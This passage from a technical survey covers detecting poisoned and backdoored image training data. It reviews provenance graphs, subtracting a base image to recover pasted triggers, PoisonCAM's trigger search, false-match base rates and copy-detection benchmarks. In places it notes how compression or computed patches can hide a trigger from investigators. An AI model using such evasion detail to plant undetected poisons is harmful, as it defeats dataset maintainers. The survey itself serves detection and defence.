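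This second stage proved hard. The study scores links by $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Over the whole pipeline, the method scored 0.85 for including the right images but only 0.35 for the directed links between them. On image-editing contests from Reddit, the directed-link score was 0.04, even though the program was given only images that belonged in each graph. Missing and reversed links both lower this score, and the study gives no separate error rate for direction.

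### A faster pipeline and its evidence for direction

*Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, from 2025, gets much of its speed by keeping known relationships between older images in a database. It works as follows:

1. Search for the suspect's nearest neighbours with one embedding per whole image.
2. Use a network to decide which of these candidates share content with the suspect.
3. Use a second network to decide the direction of each link.
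4. Follow the stored links from these candidates to their known ancestors and descendants.

The pipeline takes an average of 3.0 seconds per analysis on up to ten million images, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2018 method. In a separate breakdown at ten million images, an analysis takes about 2.3 seconds. The search takes 0.22 seconds of that and following stored links takes 0.03, so nearly all of the time goes to comparing the suspect image with its candidates.

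The tracing in step 4 follows links between whole images and doesn't search regions. Step 1 also uses whole images, so the pipeline can easily miss a small donor unless a stored link leads to it. With 50 candidates, following stored links raised the directed-link score from 0.29 to 0.66 on one benchmark and from 0.18 to 0.72 on another. The program looked up the extra links, so the gain doesn't show that it could have inferred them. An investigator searching an ordinary web crawl would have no such links.

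In a more informative test, the programs received all the related images but no stored links, so they had to determine both which images were directly related and which came first. The 2025 method's directed-link scores were between 0.20 and 0.26 on three datasets, and the 2018 method's were between 0.06 and 0.11.

The 2025 method infers direction from JPEG compression, which leaves small characteristic errors in an image. Editing a JPEG and saving it again adds a second set of errors. One network estimates the errors in both images by removing them and taking the difference, and another decides which image was edited. The method reached an $F_1$ of 86.7% on the Reddit images, most of them JPEGs, and 66.8% on a benchmark where about 80% of related pairs included a file in another format.

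The method's accuracy in identifying which image came first also varied with the edit. It averaged 92% for colour changes and was 87% for crops, but only 72% for tampering with an image's content, which is the closest of these edits to pasting in a patch. Many training sets store all their images at one size and in one format, which may erase the difference between one round of compression and two. In that case, a dated copy of the base image is better evidence of which came first.

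*Image Provenance Analysis via Graph Encoding with Vision Transformer* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to infer directions from the whole set of related images instead of from one pair at a time. The method's directed-link scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.22 in the 2025 comparison. It measures how much two images differ by adding up the distances between the embeddings of tiles at matching positions. This suits a patch pasted onto an unmoved background, but cropping shifts the same content into different tiles, so the images have to be aligned before these distances are of much use.

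### Aligning the suspect with its base and subtracting

An investigator has to align a likely base with the suspect before subtracting it. If the two differ in size or framing, the investigator can use matching keypoints to warp the base onto the suspect. Adjusting the overall colours then removes any general change in brightness or tint. Subtracting the base produces a map of the remaining differences.

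Alignment has to be very precise, because a one-pixel error at the edge between a wall with pixel value 60 and a window with value 180 leaves a difference of 120 levels, larger than many real edits. Thin outlines around every object in the difference map suggest poor alignment. If the two images already have the same size and framing, it's better to skip the warping, because it slightly changes pixel values.

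Re-encoding also leaves differences. The 2025 pipeline's model of an edited JPEG gives a simple formula for them. Leaving out random noise, the difference between suspect $x_s$ and base $x_b$ at one pixel is

$$x_s - x_b = p + (x_b + p)\,f ,$$

where $p$ is the change that the edit made and $f$ is the relative error from saving the image again.

For example, suppose a 32 by 32 patch is pasted into a photograph. At one pixel, the base value is 120, the patch changes it to 200, and saving lowers that by 4%, or 8. Then $p$ is 80, and the difference is 80 − 8 = 72. At an unedited pixel of value 120 where saving adds 5%, the difference is 6. A threshold of 20 separates the two, and the map shows a square of large differences on a faint background. Some pixels inside the square may fall below the threshold where the patch resembles the base, but the outline should still be clear.

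The investigator can now cut that square out of the suspect and search for it alone. The patch, which took up 2% of the original query, fills the new one. The cut-out should come from the suspect rather than the difference map, because the map contains a faint trace of the base. The 2018 study describes a similar earlier method by Pinto and colleagues, which searches again with only the parts of the suspect that differ from the base. Images in the collection still need to be indexed by crops or keypoints, because the patch may be a small part of its donor.

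If the perturbation is limited to 8 levels, the attacker might raise a value of 120 by 6, to 126. Saving then lowers it by 4%, or about 5 levels, which leaves a difference of about 1 from the original value. The unedited pixel in the first example has a difference of 6, so any threshold low enough to flag the altered pixel would also flag the unedited one.

The saving errors in these examples are invented, but errors of a few levels are realistic. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels with DCT coefficients and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step $q$. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, they and the resulting pixel errors have a root-mean-square size of $q/\sqrt{12}$. A step of 16 for every coefficient gives errors of about 4.6 levels, and a step of 4 gives about 1.2. The errors are smaller in smooth areas, where most coefficients are close to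 zero. Strong compression can therefore hide a perturbation of 8 levels and destroy part of it, while light compression may leave it visible.

To separate the two, the investigator can recompress the base with the suspect's rounding steps, which JPEG files record, and subtract again. Almost nothing should remain if the suspect is only a recompressed copy, but part of any perturbation should survive. Like plain subtraction, this needs the exact version of the base, and it fails if the suspect has gone through several unknown rounds of saving or resizing.

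### Finding other samples with the same trigger

Investigators can also search for a patch recovered by subtraction to find other poisons. Backdoor poisons that share a trigger often have different bases, so searching for copies of one base won't find them. If the attacker always pastes the trigger in the same place at the same size, a program can compare that area across the dataset. If the trigger's position varies, the search needs crops, keypoints or tiles. The search may also return many harmless images, since patterns such as a photo agency's watermark also repeat across many pictures.

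If the patch has not been recovered, the investigator can look for image regions that have an unusual effect on a model trained on the suspect data. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) do this for models that learn from unlabelled images in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*. Their method, PoisonCAM, groups the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. A backdoored model tends to put images with the trigger into one cluster, whatever else they show, so covering the trigger should move an image to the cluster that matches its visible content.

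PoisonCAM covers a random square of the image 256 times. Each mask gets a score $a_j$, which is 1 if the image changes cluster and otherwise increases with its distance from the centre of its usual cluster. The method then gives every pixel the average score of the masks that covered it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j m_j a_j}{\sum_j m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 at the pixels that mask $j$ covers and 0 elsewhere. If three masks cover a pixel and score 1, 1 and 0.1, the pixel gets 0.7. The square window with the highest total becomes the candidate trigger.

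An ordinary object can also score highly, because covering the only dog in a picture may change the picture's cluster. PoisonCAM therefore pastes each candidate onto 1,000 test images and counts how many change cluster. A real trigger moves many more images than a piece of ordinary background does. Qian and colleagues paste the 20 highest-scoring candidates at random positions onto other training images, use the results to train a classifier to recognise the trigger, and then run it on the whole dataset.

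In one test, attackers had poisoned 0.5% of a dataset of about 127,000 images with a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels. The trigger appeared in 96 of PoisonCAM's top 100 candidate regions, compared with 3 for an earlier method called PatchSearch. Averaged over ten such attacks with different target classes, PoisonCAM's classifier found 98.7% of the poisons with a precision of 49.3%, so roughly half of the 1,571 or so images it removed per attack were clean. PatchSearch removed about 12,800 and missed more of the poisons. PoisonCAM's precision may be acceptable for cleaning a large dataset, but an investigator needs to check an image separately before calling it poisoned.

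The search skips most images by dropping the least suspicious clusters as it goes, but it still takes a lot of computation. It typically examines about 8,000 images, which means running the model on some 2 million masked images and 8 million with a candidate pasted in. The 60-pixel search window was only slightly larger than the trigger. Recall stayed fairly stable when Qian and colleagues varied the window from 40 to 80 pixels, but a much smaller or larger trigger might be harder to find. The method works only if the trigger is confined to one area and the model has learned to respond to it, so it can't find perturbations spread over a whole image.

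Some later work looks for triggers without searching the training data. *TrojanDec* (2025) checks individual inputs to a trained model and tries to remove any trigger, using only the embeddings the model returns. It can catch an attacker using a trigger, but it doesn't identify the training samples that made the model respond to it.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes experiments with patches computed to make traffic-sign classifiers fail. When the attacked class of sign had a planted trigger, 73% of the attacks made the classifier assign the signs to the same wrong class as the trigger did. One patch placed on the sign had the same effect as an Instagram-style filter that the attacker had applied to the background. A patch computed from a model can therefore work like the trigger without resembling it, and searching the training images for that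 patch may find nothing.

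## How false matches grow with the number of comparisons

A matcher that is almost never wrong about a single pair of images can still produce thousands of false matches, because a large search involves so many pairs. A collection of $n$ images contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$ for a million images. Morra and Lamberti (2019) calculate in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* that a matcher which wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion would produce 500 false matches in a collection of that size. Doubling the collection would increase the number to about 2,000.

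### Estimating a very low error rate

Morra and Lamberti tested a dozen ways of describing images on four collections: about 202,000 photographs from insurance claims, a million photographs from Flickr (MFND), and two small sets of personal photographs. They count separate photographs of one scene as near-duplicates, as well as edited copies, because someone making a fraudulent claim may photograph the same damage twice. Of the 22,971 near-duplicate pairs listed for MFND, 18,299 are separate photographs. An investigator tracing poisoned samples would count those as false matches, since neither photograph derives from the other.

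Nobody can check $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs by hand, so Morra and Lamberti looked for hard negatives, pairs that look alike but aren't near-duplicates. In MFND, they chose 5,000 images with no known near-duplicate, compared each with a pool of 70,000 others and kept the closest pairs. About 2% of these were in fact near-duplicates, and they relabelled them. The rest make a demanding test, because a threshold that rejects them should also reject nearly all less similar pairs.

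The best result came from a network trained to retrieve pictures of the same landmark, which found 96% of the near-duplicates at a false positive rate of $1.43 \times 10^{-6}$. That rate is projected from the hard negatives. At the chosen threshold, the network wrongly accepted a tenth of them, which amounts to one false match for every ten searches. Each search covered 70,000 images, so the rate is 0.1 divided by 70,000, or $1.43 \times 10^{-6}$. Morra and Lamberti call this a minimum because the network may also accept lookalikes outside the hard set.

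At that rate, comparing every pair in a million images would give about 715,000 false matches. Even if the network found all 22,971 near-duplicate pairs, they would make up only about 3% of its matches. But Morra and Lamberti leave open whether a rate estimated on a small pool holds for a larger collection. It may not, since when they searched the insurance photographs with this network, they got about 20 times as many false matches as one version of their method had predicted.

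In a stricter 2026 measurement, Kazempourradi and colleagues searched a catalogue of 98,985 product images for 769 photographs that had no copy in it, using 36 versions of each photograph, for a total of about 2.7 billion comparisons. At that scale, a false positive rate of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to about 27 false matches, enough to set a threshold. A rate of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to fewer than three, and they considered anything under five too few. At $10^{-8}$, SSCD still found the originals of about 70% of edited images.

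### Checking new data against old

Dataset maintainers often want to check new samples against existing ones. The number of comparisons is the number of new samples times the number of existing ones, so a collection ten times as large gives ten times as many false matches. In an example from Douze and colleagues, a matcher searching a million images finds 6,000 of 10,000 copies and makes 1,500 false matches, so its precision is 80%. If the collection grows to ten million images and none of the added images is the source of a copy, the matcher still finds 6,000 copies but makes 15,000 false matches, and its precision falls to 29%.

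Poisons are usually much rarer than the copies in that example. Suppose 10,000 new samples include 100 poisons, and the existing collection holds $10^8$ samples. The matcher finds the sources of 95% of the poisons and has a false positive rate of $10^{-9}$ per comparison. For now, assume that none of the 9,900 clean samples is a copy of anything.

With $N$ existing samples and a rate of $p$, each clean sample gets $Np = 0.1$ false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

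$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np} = 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095 .$$

About 942 clean samples therefore get a false match. The matcher also flags 95 poisoned samples, so its precision is 95/1,037, or about 9%.

This is a base-rate problem, because there are 99 clean samples for every poison. If half of the 10,000 samples were poisons, the same matcher would find 4,750 of them and flag only 476 clean samples, a precision of 91%. Matching therefore works much better on a short list of already suspected samples than on a whole dataset.

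The next table repeats the original calculation for other false positive rates, keeping recall at 95%.

| False positive rate per comparison | Average false matches per clean sample | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 | 9,900 | 1% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 1 | 6,258 | 1.5% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.1 | 942 | 9% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.01 | 99 | 49% |
| $10^{-11}$ | 0.001 | 10 | 90% |

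Only the first two rates are within the range that Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure. A recall of 95% is plausible for poisons that differ from their bases by a faint perturbation, but optimistic for images assembled from several sources.

An approximate index won't help much with precision, because it skips mainly dissimilar pairs, which the matcher would have rejected anyway.

Searching regions produces even more false matches. With ten regions per image, each pair of images needs 100 comparisons. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ per comparison, a clean sample gets an average of 10 false matches, and the chance that it gets none is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The matcher therefore flags practically every clean sample, and precision falls to 1%. Raising precision back to 9% would require a rate of $10^{-11}$ per pair of regions. That could be hard to reach, since a crop of plain sky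 or a white wall looks much like thousands of others.

### When comparisons are not independent

The average number of false matches is $Np$ whether or not the comparisons are independent, as long as $p$ is the true average rate for the samples in question. Independence affects how those matches are spread. As Kazempourradi and colleagues note, the chance that a sample gets at least one false match cannot exceed $Np$. In the example, the matcher therefore flags at most 990 clean samples, and it may flag far fewer if false matches come in groups.

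Suppose 99 of the 9,900 clean samples show products on white backgrounds and have 10 false matches each, while the rest have none. The average is still 0.1 false matches per sample, but the matcher flags only 99 clean samples, and precision rises to 49%. Overlapping regions have a similar effect, because one lookalike object can appear in several crops and produce several matches.

The greater danger is that the average false-match rate changes between datasets. If the true rate were 20 times as high as the investigator expected, as it was in the insurance searches, each clean sample would get two false matches on average. The matcher would flag about 8,560 clean samples, and precision would be 1%. Morra and Lamberti found that some kinds of image produce more false matches than others. In collections about one subject, such as buildings, lookalikes also tend to form large groups.

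In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared the perceptual hash of each image in a collection of a million Flickr photographs with those of 50 others chosen at random. If the bits of a 256-bit hash were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the share of differing bits would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.031. Meta's PDQ came close, at 0.032. Blockhash, which records the brightness of blocks of the image, had a standard deviation of 0.079. About 40 independent bits would give the same spread, so unrelated images get similar Blockhash codes far more often than the code's length suggests.

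Even PDQ's results included a pair of images whose codes differed in only 10 of 256 bits, which coin tosses would practically never produce. The images may have been copies that the researchers had not removed, or they may have had a similar layout. In either case, an investigator can't calculate the rate of very close matches from the average and standard deviation alone.

Shared borders and watermarks also make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to all the images, the average distance between 64-bit DCT hashes fell from about 31 bits to 27. False matches come from the extreme low end of the distribution, so even a small drop in the average can produce many more of them. If the distances followed a bell curve, the share of pairs within 10 bits of each other would rise several hundredfold. A watermark had a smaller effect on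 the average, but at least one random pair of watermarked images had identical hashes. An investigator should therefore estimate the false positive rate on clean samples from the dataset under investigation, keeping any borders and watermarks in place.

### False matches and harmless copies

A false match links two samples that were not copied from each other or from a shared original. Matching a harmless copy is correct, so a better matcher makes fewer false matches but finds more harmless copies.

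Harmless copies can be very common. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) describes a search of over 8 billion images from the image-sharing site Pinterest, of which about 64% were near-duplicates. In one operation, people reviewed 6,700 detected copies of a single copyrighted image and found no false matches. If that image had been the base of a poison, a search for its copies would have returned thousands of correct matches unrelated to the attack. Other collections contain far fewer copies, such as MFND, where about 3% of images had a near-duplicate, even counting separate photographs of the same scene.

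In the example with 10,000 new samples, suppose the matcher now finds the source of every poison and makes no false matches. If 3% of the clean samples are altered copies of existing images, it also flags those 297 samples, and its precision as a detector of poison is 25%. If the share is 64%, as on Pinterest, precision is 1.6%.

As the existing collection grows, the number of harmless copies among the new samples rises only until every copied sample has an older version in the collection, while false matches keep increasing until the matcher has flagged every sample.

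Whether a match is false can depend on the purpose of the search. Kazempourradi and colleagues used a catalogue that shows the same artwork on cases for different phones. They count a match between two such products as false because they aim to link each image to the record of the right product. Someone tracing content would count the same match as correct because both images come from the same original artwork.

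The classification strongly affects the threshold. With most such variants removed, SSCD found the originals of 72.5% of edited images at a threshold that allowed 1% of searches to return a false match. With the variants left in and counted as errors, the threshold had to be strict enough to exclude them, and SSCD found only 23.6%. An investigator who counts harmless copies as false matches when setting a threshold could therefore miss most poisons.

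### What each remedy costs in missed poisons

A stricter threshold reduces false matches and can lose few true ones. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, lowering the false positive rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ meant that the share of edited images matched to their originals fell by 1.5 percentage points for SSCD and by 4.1 points for DINOv2, a general-purpose embedding. The loss depends heavily on the edit. When the threshold allowed false matches in 1% of searches, SSCD's score passed the threshold for 99% of images with an edit covering 1% of their area, but for only 33% when the edit covered a quarter. A stricter threshold is therefore likely to miss poisons with large pasted objects long before those with small patches.

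Raising the similarity threshold doesn't separate poisons from harmless copies, because a recompressed photograph may be closer to its original than a poison is to its base. A high enough threshold would discard the poison and keep the photograph.

Score normalisation lowers a suspect's scores when it resembles many images in a background collection. Lu and colleagues base the correction on the suspect's ten nearest neighbours in that collection. Pizzi and colleagues report that normalisation raised SSCD's average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 61.5% to 72.5%. For one older embedding that Douze and colleagues tested, average precision rose from 16.5% to 36.4%.

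The correction hides some poisons with ordinary-looking bases, and it can also fail if the background collection contains copies of the base. Suppose the suspect has a similarity of 0.95 to its source and an average similarity of 0.93 to ten copies in the background. With a multiplier of 1, its score falls to 0.02. A popular photograph could easily have that many copies in a web crawl, so the investigator should first remove from the background anything that matches the collection being searched.

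Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested a geometric check on keypoints, applying it to the best match that DINOv2 found for each image:

- Without the check, DINOv2 found the originals of 61.2% of edited images and made 180 false matches in 26,820 searches.
- Requiring 12 agreeing keypoints cut the false matches to 104 and the share of originals found to 60.4%.
- Requiring 278 removed every false match but left only 20.6% of originals found.

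They also tried a much looser similarity threshold, hoping the keypoint check would remove the extra errors. With 12 keypoints required, DINOv2 found 79.3% of the originals but made 4,390 false matches. Many of these were catalogue variants, whose artwork does line up. The check may do better against lookalikes that share only a rough layout. It would probably miss poisons made from very small or smooth images, which have few keypoints.

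Adding a second matcher works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second accepts 95% of true matches and 1% of the false ones that got past the first. If their errors are independent, the clean samples flagged in the example fall from 942 to about 10, the poisons found fall from 95 to 90, and precision rises from 9% to 90%. The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice, because the false matches that get past the first matcher are unusually similar to true ones.

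The losses can also be larger if the second matcher can't handle a particular edit. For example, requiring a perceptual hash to agree with SSCD would discard most cropped poisons. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, avoids hashes because two scans of the same page can differ too much. Its pipeline uses a fast search to propose pairs, then compares their keypoints and recognised text. Comparing text could separate two forms that share a template, but could also reject a poison if the attacker had rewritten the page.

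Sometimes two matchers agree because the content really is shared. Aubin and colleagues show two images with the same portrait but different quotations, with an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and DCT hashes that differ in only 4 bits. They treat the pair as an error because the text is different. But the portrait is the same, so someone tracing content would call the pair a harmless copy, and a second image matcher is unlikely to reject it.

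An investigator needs evidence other than similarity to tell poisons from harmless copies. One option is to keep only samples whose labels differ from their sources' labels. If 60 of the 100 poisons and 15 of the 297 harmless copies that the perfect matcher flagged have changed labels, this check leaves 75 samples, 80% of them poisons, but it discards the 40 clean-label poisons.

The label check works only after the investigator has dealt with false matches. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, two images chosen at random have different labels 90% of the time. False matches look more alike than random pairs, so their labels may agree more often, but many could still have different labels and be mistaken for relabelled copies.

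For datasets that list web addresses, the investigator can instead look for domains that have changed owner since someone recorded the original image. This excludes copies on sites that have kept the same owner, but it misses poisons that an attacker uploads to an established image host or submits directly. Domains also often change owner for ordinary reasons.

Investigators can avoid these losses by using labels and ownership to decide which samples to review first, without discarding the others. Reviewing all 1,037 flagged samples in the first example would then take about 17 hours, at a minute each.

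## Tests on images known to be copies

Researchers need images whose sources they already know to measure how many copies a matcher misses. Douze and colleagues built DISC21, a collection of such images, for a competition Facebook held in 2021. It contains one million reference images, which stand in for the older data an investigator would search, and two sets of 50,000 queries. In each set, 10,000 queries are edited copies of reference images. The other 40,000 are distractors, which are also edited but whose originals are not among the references. A matcher should return the right reference for each copy and nothing for a distractor.

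Human editors made about 40% of the copies, using two to five photo-editing tools and about three minutes on each image. A program made the rest by cropping, rotating, blurring and recolouring images, adding text or emoji, and pasting pictures into screenshots or unrelated photographs. It usually combined several of these edits. Douze and colleagues made the edits harder than those that online platforms typically see, and adjusted them until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%.

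Scores depend heavily on which queries a study uses. The organisers released the development queries early in the competition and gave out the answers for half of them. They withheld the answers for the other 25,000, the hidden half, until the competition ended. The final queries were harder because the program applied more edits to each image and some edits were new, such as photographing a picture on a screen or in print.

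### Scoring with a single threshold

The usual score is micro average precision. The scoring program puts the matches for all queries into one list, with the most confident at the top, and calculates

$$\mu\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{i} p(i)\,\Delta r(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the precision of the top $i$ matches and $\Delta r(i)$ is the recall that match $i$ adds. A wrong match adds no recall, and it lowers the precision of every correct match below it.

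Suppose there are three queries, two copies and a distractor. One copy matches its source with a similarity of 0.9 and the other with 0.6, while the distractor matches an unrelated image at 0.7. Precision is 1 at the first correct match and 2/3 at the second, and each adds half of the recall, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. Each copy's source ranks first in its search, but no threshold separates both copies from the distractor.

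Many studies also report recall at 90% precision, the largest share of copies that a matcher can find while at least 90% of its matches are right. In the example this is 50%, because accepting the match at 0.6 would lower precision to 67%. This measure is easier to interpret because it describes a threshold that someone could use. But the same threshold would give lower precision in a dataset where copies are rarer than in DISC21, where they make up a fifth of the queries.

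Requiring one threshold for all queries lowers scores a lot. One version of SSCD that Pizzi and colleagues tested ranked the right source first for 69.8% of the copies, but its micro average precision was only 50.4%. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) measures the effect of distractors by removing them, which raised a baseline model's score from 51.6% to 64.6%. With the distractors included, training a model to rank all pairs in one list, as the metric does, raised the score from 51.6% to 55.9%.

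### The 2021 challenge and SSCD

The challenge had two tracks. The descriptor track required a single embedding of at most 256 numbers for each image, so that a search could compare images quickly. The matching track allowed any method, including comparing two images directly.

The team titanshield2 had the top score in the descriptor track, 74.2% on the final queries, but could not win the prize because it did not share its full method. The prize went to Yokoo, whose model, described in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (2021), scored 63.5%. The model had scored 77.4% on the hidden half of the development queries. Training on the released answers had raised the score from 64.4% to 75.6%, before a last round of processing. Yokoo suggests that the hand-made edits in that training data were valuable because a program can't easily imitate them.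 The drop to 63.5% suggests that a matcher may do much worse on harder edits, including some its designers had not seen.

In the matching track, the team VisionForce won with a score of 83.3%, and the team "separate" came second with 82.9%. At 90% precision, however, the runner-up found 79.2% of the copies and the winner only 73.1%, so an investigator who wanted few false matches would have done better with the runner-up's system. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) suggests that VisionForce's scores may have been less comparable from one query to another. VisionForce's system also used 33 neural networks and needed about 900 gigabytes to store its descriptions of the reference images, compared with about 1 gigabyte for entries in the descriptor track.

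Papakipos and colleagues found that severe crops and pasting into unrelated images were the hardest edits. VisionForce retrieved about half of the originals when only 6–12% of the picture remained after cropping. When the copied picture covered less than a fifth of a larger image, it found the original about 80% of the time. Each further edit to the same image reduced the score by more than the one before. Copies made by hand were generally easier to match than those made automatically.

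SSCD, which followed soon after the challenge, scored 61.5% on the development queries, or 72.5% with score normalisation. A larger version scored 63.7%, or 75.3% with normalisation. SimCLR, the general-purpose training method that SSCD builds on, scored 13.1% and 33.9%. Training for copy detection therefore brought a large benefit, but part of it may be specific to DISC21. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the benchmark's edits come from the same software library that was used to train some of these models. When they tested on product photographs instead, the models trained on DISC21 still did best, but by a smaller margin.

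### Training labels from tracked pixels

A network trained only on whether one image is a copy of another must infer which parts correspond. Lu and colleagues supply this information during training with a method called CopyNCE, which uses their program's record of where each pixel of a training copy came from.

The record is a table that maps each pixel of the copy to its position in the original. At the start, every position maps to itself. Suppose the program crops out a region 100 pixels wide whose top-left corner is at (40, 20). Position (0, 0) in the copy now maps to (40, 20). Flipping the crop from left to right makes (0, 0) map to (139, 20), the region's top-right corner. If the program then pastes the result into another photograph with its top-left corner at (10, 30), the entry for (10, 30) becomes (139, 20), and pixels of the surrounding photograph have no entry. Changing the colours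 does not alter the table.

With two copies of one original, the program can combine their tables to find the pixels they share. The overlap between tile $i$ of one image and tile $j$ of the other sets the target proportion $q_{ij}$, and for tile $i$ the network tries to reduce

$$\ell_i = -\sum_j q_{ij}\log p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

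where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the tiles' embeddings, $\tau$ is 1/16, and $k$ runs over all tiles in the other image. The loss is lowest when the proportions $p_{ij}$ that the network computes equal the targets. Neighbouring tiles of grass or brick look much alike, so the network has to learn small differences to separate them. A separate loss still teaches it whether the whole images match.

Lu and colleagues trained two kinds of model in this way, a descriptor that gives each image one embedding and the matcher that examines images in pairs. Adding the tile labels raised the matcher's score from 70.9% to 83.5%, but raised the descriptor's only from 68.9% to 70.5%. This may be because the descriptor has to compress each image into 512 numbers, while the matcher can compare the tiles directly.

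The tile labels have to be accurate. When Lu and colleagues instead paired each tile with the one whose embedding was most similar, the descriptor's score fell to 57.0% at best, well below its score with no tile labels. Exact tracking needs a record of every edit. No such record exists for the copies that people edited by hand, so Lu and colleagues could use only whole-image labels when they trained further on DISC21's released answers.

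### Comparing the matcher and the descriptor

The matcher scored at most 88.7% on the hidden half, with a recall of 83.9% at 90% precision. The descriptor's best figures were 72.6% and 68.4%, after score normalisation. If the hidden half contains 5,000 of the 10,000 copies, the matcher would find about 4,195 of them and make about 466 false matches. That is roughly two false matches per 100 million pairs, as the search covers 25 billion pairs of images.

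The matcher's score also depends on the first search, which uses descriptors to find up to 400 candidates for each query. The right source is among them for 94.3% of the copies. One run of the matcher then cuts the list to ten, which still include the source for 93.4% of the copies, so the matcher's score cannot exceed 93.4%.

Comparing crops of the images, as well as the whole images, raised the matcher's score from 83.5% to 87.4% at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, and from 85.8% to 88.7% at 336 by 336 pixels. The larger input size alone therefore gives more than half of the benefit of crops, without needing 260 comparisons for each pair of images. Lu and colleagues consider crops nearly impossible to use in practice because they require so much computation. The search for candidates used crops even when the matcher didn't, so a system that never used them would probably score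 lower.

The table shows which queries and extra steps lie behind each figure. SSCD's recall figures come from Lu and colleagues.

| System | Queries | Extra steps | Micro average precision | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | Development | None | 61.5% | 38.3% |
| SSCD | Development | Score normalisation | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| CopyNCE descriptor | Hidden half | None | 70.5% | 63.6% |
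| CopyNCE descriptor | Hidden half | Score normalisation | 72.6% | 68.4% |
| CopyNCE matcher | Hidden half | Larger input | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| CopyNCE matcher | Hidden half | Larger input, crops | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Yokoo | Final | Training on released answers, adjusted embeddings | 63.5% | 55.4% |
| titanshield2 | Final | Not published | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| CopyNCE descriptor | Final | Training on released answers, rescaled embeddings | 65.8% | 61.0% |
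| VisionForce | Final | 33 networks, crops | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| CopyNCE matcher | Final | Training on released answers, larger input | 85.6% | 80.0% |

With normalisation, SSCD and the CopyNCE descriptor are only 0.1 points apart in micro average precision, which is too little to rank them, especially as Pizzi and colleagues describe a test on all 50,000 development queries and Lu and colleagues used half. The CopyNCE descriptor has a clearer advantage in recall. On the final queries, it beat every entry whose method is public, but titanshield2's 2021 score is more than eight points higher.

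All these scores could be much lower for unfamiliar edits. Lu and colleagues also tested their models on AnyPattern, a benchmark of unusual and severe edits that they had left out of training. The best score was 31.7%, and the right source came first for only 37.8% of the queries. SSCD scored 14.2%.

### Lookalikes that are not copies

DISC21's distractors are mostly ordinary photographs, and few closely resemble a reference image. *A Benchmark and Asymmetrical-Similarity Learning for Practical Image Copy Detection* (Wang, Sun and Yang, 2022) argues that this makes the test unrealistically easy. Its benchmark, NDEC, adds queries that look like a reference image but are not copies of it. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) reports that NDEC has 49,252 queries, of which 24,252 are lookalikes and 25,000 come from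 the hidden half of DISC21.

SSCD's score falls to 42.4% on NDEC, or 46.6% with normalisation. Kim and colleagues give these figures in a table, but elsewhere in their paper they give the normalised score as 23.3%, exactly half. The higher figure fits better with other studies' results. Normalisation adds only about 4 points on NDEC, compared with 11 on DISC21. It lowers the similarity scores of images that resemble many others, so it may do little to lower the score of a lookalike that resembles just one reference.

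The CopyNCE matcher scored 72.5%, ahead of the previous best of 64.1%. Lu and colleagues credit its tile-by-tile comparison of two images, which can reveal small differences that a single embedding misses. But its recall at 90% precision was only 36.8%, compared with 83.9% on DISC21. Many lookalikes evidently score higher than true copies, so a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejects most of the copies.

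Lookalikes typically show the same object or place from another angle or at another time. Papakipos and colleagues also found that false matches in the 2021 challenge often showed the same object or face from a slightly different viewpoint. Matchers did worse on pictures of faces because DISC21 takes these from videos, and many of them differ only slightly. The same problem is likely in any dataset with several photographs from one session, such as product catalogues or frames from a film.

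Wang and colleagues also try to use the direction of copying. An edited copy contains content from its source, but the source doesn't contain what the editor added. The usual similarity score is the same in both directions, so they train a matcher whose score can depend on which image is the query. This improved detection, but the CopyNCE matcher, which makes an ordinary prediction of whether two images match, has since outperformed it.

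Lu and colleagues show that the descriptor's similarity falls sharply as the copied area shrinks, and that the matcher handles small areas better. Both models miss copies distorted so heavily that little of the original remains visible.

### Edits designed to defeat a matcher

Some of the final queries contain changes that Douze and colleagues designed to hide a copy from neural networks. SSCD was fairly robust to these changes. In a test without distractors, its score fell from 81.2% to 71.9% when the changes targeted SSCD, and to no lower than 77.9% when they targeted other networks. Two older matchers lost more, one of them over three-quarters of its score in the worst case.

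Across the challenge, Papakipos and colleagues found that these changes did little harm compared with crops and pasting, although a few entries were very sensitive to some of them. They suggest that the changes often targeted the wrong network, and that combining several networks protected many entries. The organisers had no access to the entries when they made the changes, so the results don't show how well a matcher would resist someone who could test edits against it.

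### How the test copies differ from poisons

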